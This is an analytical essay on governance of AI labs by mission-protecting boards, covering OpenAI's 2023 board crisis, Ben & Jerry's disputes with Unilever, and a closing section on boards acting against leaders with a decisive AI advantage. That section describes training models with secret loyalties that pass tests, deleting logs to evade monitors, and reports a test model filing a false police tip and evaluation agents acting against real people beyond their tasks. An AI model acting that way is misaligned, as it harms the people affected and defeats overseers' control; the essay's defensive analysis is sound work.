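The nonprofit then had six directors: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman in a video call without Brockman, who resigned in protest. They publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them. According to press reports that Fried and Reiter cite, they also worried that he was commercialising products too quickly.

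Microsoft, which had a 49% economic stake in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, learned only minutes beforehand that the board would dismiss Altman. It publicly supported OpenAI but privately joined other investors and OpenAI's senior managers in pressing the board to take him back. The board refused, and on 19 November it told staff that dismissing him was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

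The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal, and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier. On 22 November the board gave in and reinstated Altman. All the directors except Adam D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

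Nobody had outvoted the directors or successfully challenged them in court. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told them that it could not be their duty to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That was right in principle, since a charity devoted to safe AI might prefer no company to a dangerous one. But letting OpenAI collapse would not have stopped the work, because most of the people who knew how to do it would have carried on at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority over them.

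### Money and computing power

Investors without votes can still refuse to invest again. Fried and Reiter link OpenAI's 2024 restructuring plan partly to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that had made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' profits. SoftBank could set this condition without a board seat because OpenAI needed the money.

Microsoft also had power over OpenAI as its supplier. Much of its investment reportedly took the form of credits for its own cloud computing service, which OpenAI could not spend with other suppliers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

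Eldar and Ørberg conclude that a nonprofit's voting control may become "effectively meaningless" when its company relies this heavily on an outside investor. That fairly describes OpenAI's position in 2023, but Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Microsoft's share price fell on the news of Altman's dismissal, and a supplier that cuts off a leading lab may drive it to a competitor. A lab that buys computing power from several companies is therefore harder to threaten, unless they all object to the same decision.

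### Staff paid in shares

A young company rarely has enough cash to match the salaries that AI researchers can get elsewhere, so it pays them partly in shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, calls such employees and suppliers who hold shares "superstakeholders". Like any shareholder, they want the company's value to rise, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

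Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and holds shares worth $10 million. If the guardians delay a product and the company's value falls by 20%, she loses $2 million, or four years' salary. An engineer paid only in cash would lose nothing immediately, and might welcome the delay if it made the company safer to work for.

OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake in November 2023. Investors who had planned to buy employees' shares were pulling out, and some were considering valuing the company's equity at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back, employees could sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

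Employees who threaten to resign usually risk unemployment, and each has reason to wait for the others to go first. Microsoft removed both obstacles by assuring all of OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for them. It is unclear from the letter how many people signed because of their shares. Some may have trusted Altman more than the board, and others may have followed their colleagues.

### A chief executive whom both groups prefer

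Investors and staff can put far more pressure on a board when they want the same person in charge. Microsoft could offer jobs to Altman and the OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him, and it would gain an established research team if they came. The board had no comparable candidate. It appointed two interim chief executives in three days, the first of whom signed the letter asking for Altman's return. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, had a former chief executive ready to take over when it replaced the company's board.

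A failed attempt to dismiss a chief executive can also weaken the controlling body for years, because the chief executive then has less reason to fear another attempt. In OpenAI's case, Fried and Reiter presume that the new directors got their seats partly because people expected them to behave differently from the old ones.

### Whether the board explained itself badly

The board might have kept more support if it had explained the dismissal better. Its statement accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples. One complaint that emerged later was that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Employees who heard only the general accusation had little reason to risk their jobs and shares to support the board.

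*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a related explanation as speculation. The board had no shareholders to answer to and was far from the company's daily work, so it may have misjudged how staff and Microsoft would react. Sutskever and Murati had both worked with the board during the dismissal, but it lost their support within three days, which supports this reading.

A fuller explanation from the board would probably have divided the staff, and a threat from 300 employees would have been much easier to resist than one from 700. But explaining more would not have changed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's servers or given the board a successor the staff wanted. The episode is therefore good evidence that votes alone are not enough, but weaker evidence that a well-prepared board with the same votes would have lost.

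### Rivals who will build it anyway

Rivals put pressure on guardians without threatening them. If a lab gives up a profitable product because it is dangerous, a competitor can sell something similar, and the engineers who worked on it can take their knowledge there or start their own company. Fried and Reiter therefore expect guardians to do the public little good if only one or two labs have them.

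Competition can lead even guardians who care nothing for money to release a model. If the nearest rival is three months behind, refusing to release it keeps that capability off the market for about three months. The guardians have to weigh that delay against the income and influence the lab would lose. In February 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter quote, Anthropic loosened a commitment to pause work on models it classed as dangerous, so that it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

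Three months could still be valuable if the lab used them to fix the fault or warn others about it. The argument from competition is also weakest for the leading lab, because its restraint delays everyone's access the most. But guardians at every lab can tell themselves that a rival is about to catch up, and they will often have to rely on their own managers to judge how close the rival is.

### Two decades of compromise at Ben & Jerry's

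OpenAI's directors had almost complete legal control over their company and tried to use it. The Ben & Jerry's directors had much less legal control, and their private compromises with Unilever lasted two decades.

Under the 2000 agreement, the board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, and the self-appointing independent directors held the other nine. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and for what the agreement called the "essential integrity of the brand". It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the business.

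This division gave each side something the other needed. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the directors, they objected that closing it would devastate the local economy, and Unilever agreed to keep it open. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever during these years but did not do so until 2022.

### The break over sales in Israel

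An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. In about 2014, campaigners began pressing the board to end sales in those territories. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not lawfully sell in Tel Aviv and refuse to sell in a West Bank settlement.

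On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence promising that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not agreed to this and told NBC News that the announcement did not reflect its position.

More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger, the licensee, sued. In June 2022, with six months left on his license, Unilever settled by giving him permanent ownership of the business, including the rights to the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic.

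Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever in July 2022. Under a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, but Unilever could reject a choice if its objection was reasonable. Unilever objected to her first choices, and an arbitrator found the objection reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and public statements about Israel. Unilever denied the claims.

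In late 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned when the company required them to sign its code of conduct. By January 2026 only the owner's two appointees remained, though the company planned to appoint a new independent chair. The former directors were asking a court to let them challenge the changes.

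A few months before the removals, van den Hoek (2025) judged in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that the board's composition was a "surprisingly resilient" protection for the mission and more effective than contractual promises. The board's first 20 years support that view, but its last months suggest that even a self-appointing board may not survive if the owner can rewrite the company's rules and is willing to defend the change in court.

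### The case that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Guardians do not answer to investors, and nobody can reliably reward them for advancing a mission as vague as benefiting society, so they may take extreme risks with other people's money and misjudge what will help the mission. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. At Ben & Jerry's, sales in the territories became permanent. At OpenAI, Altman stayed while most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati later founded competing companies.

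They do not claim that such guardians will always fail, and two cases could not support that claim. If each company with guardians of this kind had a 50% chance of a similar disaster, both would suffer one a quarter of the time. If the chance were 22%, both would suffer one about 5% of the time. The two disasters give investors a reason to be careful, but they are consistent with a wide range of failure rates.

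The harm to Unilever is also hard to measure. Its shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, but the company published disappointing results in the same week. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, but many other things affected the price during that period. New York State's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever's shares, or less than 0.1% of the company. The chief executive's departure, which Fried and Reiter list among the consequences, also followed a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK.

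Fried and Reiter argue that the board exceeded its mandate, because the historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and ingredients, and the company's charter describes that mission as "nonpartisan". But the directors could reasonably cite the same passage of the charter, which commits the company to eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities". A narrower purpose clause might have prevented the dispute, but it might also have left the directors unable to object to the closure of the Vermont factory.

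The claim that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the directors had done nothing, Altman would also have remained in charge, and some researchers might have left anyway. Fried acknowledged in his interview with Gioino that he was judging the directors by the results, not calling them bad people. By that standard they failed, because they lost seats they could have used later with better evidence or more support.

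OpenAI's board, like the Ben & Jerry's directors, lost because others had the practical power to defeat it. Both boards had too little power for what they attempted.

### The case that guardians give in to money

The more common worry is that guardians will give up the mission gradually, without a public fight. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift". In their account, it begins when a takeover bidder offers to make a responsible company more profitable by dropping its social commitments. Suppose a shareholder would pay $1,000 to keep the company responsible, and the bid would earn her an extra $50. If her shares have a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing the bid is worth only 10 cents to her, so she sells. Directors who foresee this will drop the commitments themselves to avoid a takeover.

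Foundation control prevents drift caused by a takeover, because no bidder can buy the foundation's votes. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders while giving large stakes to staff and suppliers, who can do more damage to a private company than ordinary shareholders can. On this view, OpenAI's commercial turn had begun before November 2023, and the board discovered how little power it had only when it tried to resist.

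Eldar and Ørberg reach a similar conclusion by concentrating on Microsoft, which got its way although OpenAI's board was formally independent of it.

The people who can enforce a mission may have little interest in doing so. Anthropic's lawyers said in 2023 that the company and its large, long-standing shareholders could sue the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who let the company pursue an unsafe but profitable strategy.

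Drift is hard to distinguish from a sensible change of mind, which weakens this diagnosis. A board that approves a profitable release may have given in to investors, or it may have examined the evidence and found the model safe. The dramatic failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI may also attract more attention than gradual concessions that did more harm.

### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

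A remedy for reckless guardians can make timid ones worse.

| Remedy | Effect if guardians give in to money | Effect if guardians act recklessly |
|---|---|---|
| Let a large majority of investors dismiss them | Makes them more timid | Gives investors a way to stop them |
| Let nobody in or around the company dismiss them | Protects them from formal threats, but not from staff leaving | Leaves the company stuck with them |
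| Tie employees' share awards to safety | Gives staff less reason to resist caution | Gives guardians more power over staff if they judge the results |
| Let a public supervisor dismiss them | Helps if the supervisor can recognise neglect | Helps if it acts in time |
| Set the same safety rules for every lab | Reduces the cost of refusing a dangerous product | Has little direct effect |

Fried and Reiter favour letting investors end the arrangement, which was the purpose of Anthropic's termination clause as first described. They expect investors to leave guardians alone when humanity is in danger, partly for fear of public criticism, but this requires investors to recognise the danger. In 2023 neither Microsoft nor most of OpenAI's staff accepted the board's judgement, and a termination clause would have let investors overturn it sooner.

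*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests changing what staff and lenders stand to gain. A lab could promise employees more shares after three years if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But some harms would take longer than three years to appear, and few researchers would wait ten years for their pay. An outside assessor would also have to measure the results, because a board that had drifted from its safety goals could declare them met.

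A lab could also take out a low-interest loan that converts into shares if the lab abandons its mission. Suppose a lab is worth $50 billion before debt and has a $1 billion loan that would convert into 10% of its shares. Abandoning the mission would cut the value of the existing shareholders' stake from $49 billion to $45 billion. The lab could use such loans to pay its staff in cash instead of shares. But someone would still have to decide when the lab had abandoned its mission, and few lenders would accept a low return to protect that mission.

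A supervisor with no shares in the lab could in principle remove both reckless and timid guardians, so it suits the two diagnoses better than an investor vote does. It would bring the delays and political risks of any state supervisor, and it could not make engineers stay. Guardians can reduce the risk of engineers leaving by explaining their limits to staff well before a dispute, lining up a successor and making sure the lab has more than one supplier of computing power.

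None of these steps would stop a rival from building what the lab had refused to build. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to private arrangements. Fried and Reiter also warn regulators not to count on labs to adopt strong guardians voluntarily. Sutskever and Murati had both seen OpenAI's guardians fail, and according to Gioino, neither included guardians when they set up their own new companies.

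## Whether a foundation board could act in time against leaders with a decisive AI advantage

OpenAI's board lost in 2023 because the company could not run without the staff who threatened to leave. A chief executive who defies a board normally needs staff too, including engineers to run the computers, accountants to pay the bills and guards to open the building, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that dependence and let a few people seize power with hardly any help.

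### How leaders could stop needing their staff

Davidson and colleagues see three dangers. AI systems could replace employees, officials and soldiers while obeying a single leader. Someone could train a system to serve him secretly while it appeared to serve everyone. And a few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking or planning strategy. The paper is mainly about how politicians, military officers or the heads of AI labs could seize whole countries. A lab's guardians would face an earlier stage, when the leaders were still working towards a decisive AI advantage, meaning a lead in AI capability large enough to let them override rivals, regulators or their own board.

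Suppose a lab's chief executive and two trusted engineers alter the training of a new model so that it puts the chief executive's instructions above everyone else's but behaves normally in tests. The lab uses the model to write code, guard its network and help train the next model, which inherits the loyalty. As the models take over more of the work, the lab stops replacing people who leave. Eventually the guardians find out and get the board to dismiss the chief executive.

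A board's vote to replace a chief executive works only because other people treat it as binding. System administrators close the old chief executive's accounts, and managers take instructions from the new one. If the old chief executive has an AI model that controls the accounts, he can keep his access despite the vote. The board can still turn to banks, courts and electricity companies, which remain outside his control. But it has lost its quickest means of enforcement, and he may soon be able to ignore those outsiders too.

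No public evidence suggests that any lab's leaders have tried this, and AI cannot yet run a lab without people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

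A lab's leaders therefore still depend on people who could refuse, though perhaps not for long. Between March and October, the odds of an agent completing a two-to-four-hour task rose from about 0.3 to 0.85. If the odds grew by the same factor over the next seven months, agents would complete 71% of such tasks by May 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on only two measurements, and such tasks are only part of running a lab.

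### Four steps and an illustrative timetable

To stop such leaders, guardians have to notice the problem, agree on a response, act lawfully and be obeyed. The time they need is the sum of the four steps:

*T* = *t*(notice) + *t*(agree) + *t*(act) + *t*(be obeyed)

They succeed only if every step works, so their chance of success is a product:

*P* = *p*(notice) × *p*(agree) × *p*(act) × *p*(be obeyed)

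Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have worked. If each is 80%, the guardians succeed 41% of the time. Making any one step certain raises this to 51%. But if there is only a 10% chance that anyone will obey them, their overall chance of success cannot exceed 10%, however vigilant and united they are. The chance of being obeyed falls the longer the guardians take to notice, because the models will have taken over more of the staff's work.

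The timetable below is illustrative. It combines dated cases from different organisations, none of which involved leaders using AI against their board.

| Step | Slow response | Fast response |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 72 days: Anthropic finds a false police tip sent by its own model | 1 day: an assumption, with technical staff watching continuously |
| Agree | 11 days: Anthropic goes from finding the tip to disclosing it | 10 hours: Hershey's trustees meet and reject the bids |
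| Act lawfully | 24 days: Novo Nordisk announces and holds a shareholders' meeting | Same day: OpenAI's directors dismiss Sam Altman by video call |
| Be obeyed | 56 days: Tata's dismissed chairman leaves the group's other boards | 5 days: OpenAI's dispute ends, although the board loses |
| Total | 163 days | About 6½ days |

If the trouble began on 18 July, the date of the false tip, the slow board would regain control on 28 December.

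AI can do a lot of work in that time. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Leaders with the same agents could run 44 efforts of that length during the slow response, or one during the fast response with almost three days to spare. Each effort would total 880,000 hours of agent work, as many hours as 440 people work in a year at 2,000 hours each.

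Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. A chief executive has no comparable way to check whether a plan to defy the board will work. He would also have to wait for people to reply and for equipment to arrive, and extra agents would not shorten those waits much. So the comparison gives an idea of how much planning and research leaders could do while guardians deliberated, but not of how quickly the leaders could take power.

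### Noticing what the models are doing

The longer detection time comes from an automated test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form, which the model filled in as someone who might have seen a suspect. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

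Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. The company disclosed it on 9 October. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

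The tip sat in Anthropic's logs for ten weeks, though nobody had tried to hide it. Leaders planning to defy their board could delete logs or stop keeping them. A lab might monitor its strongest models more closely than it monitored this test, but those models are also becoming harder to monitor.

Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind that announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. If a lab's leaders had made both systems secretly loyal to them, the monitor might overlook whatever they told the other system to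 do.

Guardians could notice a plot sooner if they employed technical staff with permanent access to the lab's records of training, computing use and internal deployment. These staff might learn within a day that someone had switched off a model's logs. The guardians could not rely on unusual spending to reveal a plot, because Udinmwen reports that some researchers already use up to $23,000 of coding agents a day. Three conspirators who each used that much would spend about $11 million in 163 days, which could pass for ordinary research at a large lab.

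The guardians' staff also could not read everything the agents wrote. If each of 10,000 agents wrote one page an hour for 88 hours, a person reading 40 pages an hour would need 11 working years to read it all. The staff would need AI to do most of the reading, preferably from another developer, so that the lab's leaders could not have tampered with it. But every extra person or system with access to a lab's secrets gives spies and thieves another way to steal them.

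Outside evaluators could help too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require every frontier lab to give embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Guardians need to get such figures directly from the evaluator to judge how long the lab will still depend on its staff.

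Evaluators can also cause harm. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. It had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI could resume most of its testing about a month after disclosing the incident. If a lab's guardians relied on a single evaluator, a similar pause could leave them without warnings when they needed them.

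### Agreeing before there is an emergency

Guardians can save time by agreeing in advance on events that trigger a response. For example, the lab's permission to train new models could lapse if its logs stopped for more than 24 hours, and only the guardians could renew it. Leaders would then gain nothing by dividing the guardians or keeping a seat vacant, because the lab could not resume training until the guardians agreed. Danish law uses a similar default for changes to a foundation's charter.

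Automatic powers shorten the time needed to agree and act, but they also produce false alarms. Suppose a daily check gives a false alarm once every 200 days, or about 1.8 times a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attempt to defy the board is 1% a year, and that the check would always catch it. Only about one alarm in 180 would then be real. Guardians would soon learn to dismiss alarms without investigating, and leaders could encourage this by deliberately setting off a few.

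The automatic response should therefore be mild and easy to reverse. Stopping new training for 48 hours would cost the lab some money and give the guardians time to meet. Cutting off customers could harm hospitals and businesses that rely on the lab's models, so it should require a vote.

The choice of trigger matters as much as the response. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain levels of capability if safety has not kept up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees with that emphasis. It sees more promise in capping the computing power that labs may spend on AI research, and it expects contested judgements about risk to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Guardians would have the same difficulty judging risk. Outsiders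 can count computing power, as they can a foundation's payouts, though a lab could disguise research by recording it as work for customers.

Triggers must also apply long before a product launch, because one tied only to release would miss the most dangerous period. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but leaders who wanted to use a model against their own board would have no reason to release it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

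### Keeping the models and computers in other hands

Even a board that notices a problem and votes quickly will fail if nobody carries out its decision. The board could prepare by giving an outside custodian control over something the leaders cannot do without.

One option is to control access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A custodian could hold the encryption keys and allow access only while both the managers and the guardians consented. The foundation could also own the models and license them to the company, much as IKEA's stores depend on a licence from a second foundation. But a licence would not stop leaders who already had an unprotected copy.

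Computing power is harder to steal, because it fills whole buildings and uses a lot of electricity. A cloud supplier could promise to suspend the lab's account when the guardians gave a valid order. In 2023 OpenAI's supplier, Microsoft, used its position to support Altman, so the contract would have to bind the supplier before any dispute. A supplier with shares in the lab would still have a reason to try to avoid its obligation. A lab that ran its own data centres would need somebody else to control whether they were switched on.

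With such arrangements, guardians could enforce a dismissal in hours instead of weeks, even if the lab's staff or models did not comply. But anyone who bribed, threatened or misled a majority of the guardians could shut down a leading AI lab. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that giving five people decisions as important as those of Anthropic's trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The risk would be much greater if the trustees also controlled the computers.

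A founder could reduce this risk by dividing the power between the guardians and the custodian. The guardians could order a stop, but only the custodian would hold the keys, and it could not run the models. Each stop could expire after two weeks unless a court extended it. A captured board could then interrupt the lab's work for a while but could not use its AI.

Davidson and colleagues also propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and audit them for secret loyalties. Such a model could refuse to work for a dismissed chief executive, as the lab's human staff can now. But retraining a model is far easier than winning over a thousand employees, so this safeguard would also require preventing the leaders from altering the weights on their own.

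### A waiting period for stronger models

Amodei's proposed law would also require a lab that develops a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

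A waiting period gives guardians more time to notice a problem, agree on what to do, act and be obeyed, but it does not speed up any of these steps. Sixty days would be ample for a shareholders' meeting like Novo Nordisk's, but too short if the guardians took 72 days to notice the problem. The slow response in the timetable would take almost twice as long as the 90-day wait.

Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of only 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei says it may grow. The Straits Times attributes the gap between his proposal and his company's practice to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. If recursive self-improvement ran through six more generations of Claude, as he supposes, the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

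The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Lifland reports the following median estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. They have wide uncertainty and assume that a lab applies the wait to every improvement in its models.

| Length of wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
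|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3½–5 months |

Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. But Amodei says the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Some of those problems might have helped an insider as well as an outside hacker.

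A waiting period bans the use of a new model for improving AI, but not for other purposes. During the wait, a chief executive attempting a takeover could use the lab's strongest model to plan a campaign against the board or to look for ways into the custodian's systems. Outsiders might not know the model existed. The guardians' staff and the evaluators would therefore need access to it, and to records of how people were using it, from the first day.

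Managers can also end a voluntary wait whenever they want. The lab's board could make Anthropic's 14-day wait a binding rule that managers could not shorten without the guardians' consent. Dishonest leaders might still break the rule secretly, but they would be disobeying the board rather than changing their own policy, which would give the guardians a clear reason to dismiss them.

### Acting while leaders still need people

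The best case for a foundation board is that it can put most safeguards in place before any emergency. A lab's leaders still need hundreds of people who could object or resign. To give a model a secret loyalty, they would have to interfere with its training, which other employees might notice. A board could forbid anyone to change a model's training alone, require the lab to log every use of its strongest models, and hire auditors to look for hidden loyalties. It could take several months to adopt these measures without losing much.

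Limits on access to the lab's strongest model would protect the lab from spies and help it win customers' trust, so leaders who don't intend to defy the board also have reasons to accept them. If a chief executive fought hard against a ban on unlogged access, the board would have an early warning of possible defiance.

The labs' own statements would make such resistance awkward, because guardians who proposed strict internal controls would only be asking the leaders to act on their own warnings. In June 2026 Anthropic urged AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own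 work*).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues instead that people should take Amodei's writing seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power, and doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. A board whose members owe their seats to the founders only partly answers that objection. Early controls also have drawbacks the board can see, such as slower research, while the danger they prevent may never arise. A board that meets a few times a year and hears mostly from managers could easily delay these controls until the leaders no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

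### When only a state could act

Once AI had replaced most of a lab's staff, a foundation without custody of the models or computers would have little left except its legal rights. A state, by contrast, can arrest people, order an electricity company to cut off a data centre, and forbid banks and chip makers to deal with a lab, even if those companies have no contract with the foundation.

Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous training and internal use of models, as well as commercial releases, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power. He expects "many huge problems" but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

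Speed would be one problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. In the Hershey case, a judge took 12 days to block a sale that everyone could see coming, which is enough time for three runs like OpenAI's 88-hour one. A government might also hesitate to stop its country's leading lab for fear of helping a foreign rival.

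A state would have longer to act than a board, because the leaders' advantage would not be decisive until they could override regulators too. But the state would still have to act after the leaders had stopped needing their staff and before they could resist the police. That period might be short, and officials who learned of the danger only at its start would have to go through the same four steps as the guardians.

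A government that took over a lab's computers to stop a coup would gain the same advantage the lab's leaders had, and Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the people who might use AI loyal to them to seize power. A law could reduce this risk by letting officials shut down a lab's models but not run them, and by requiring a court to review the shutdown within days.

Guardians could save a state some time. If they had their own staff and access, they might know about the danger weeks before any official, and a charter could oblige them to report it immediately. Their formal vote to dismiss the leaders would also help a court. A judge could order suppliers to stop taking instructions from people who no longer had any right to run the company, without having to decide whether a model was dangerous.
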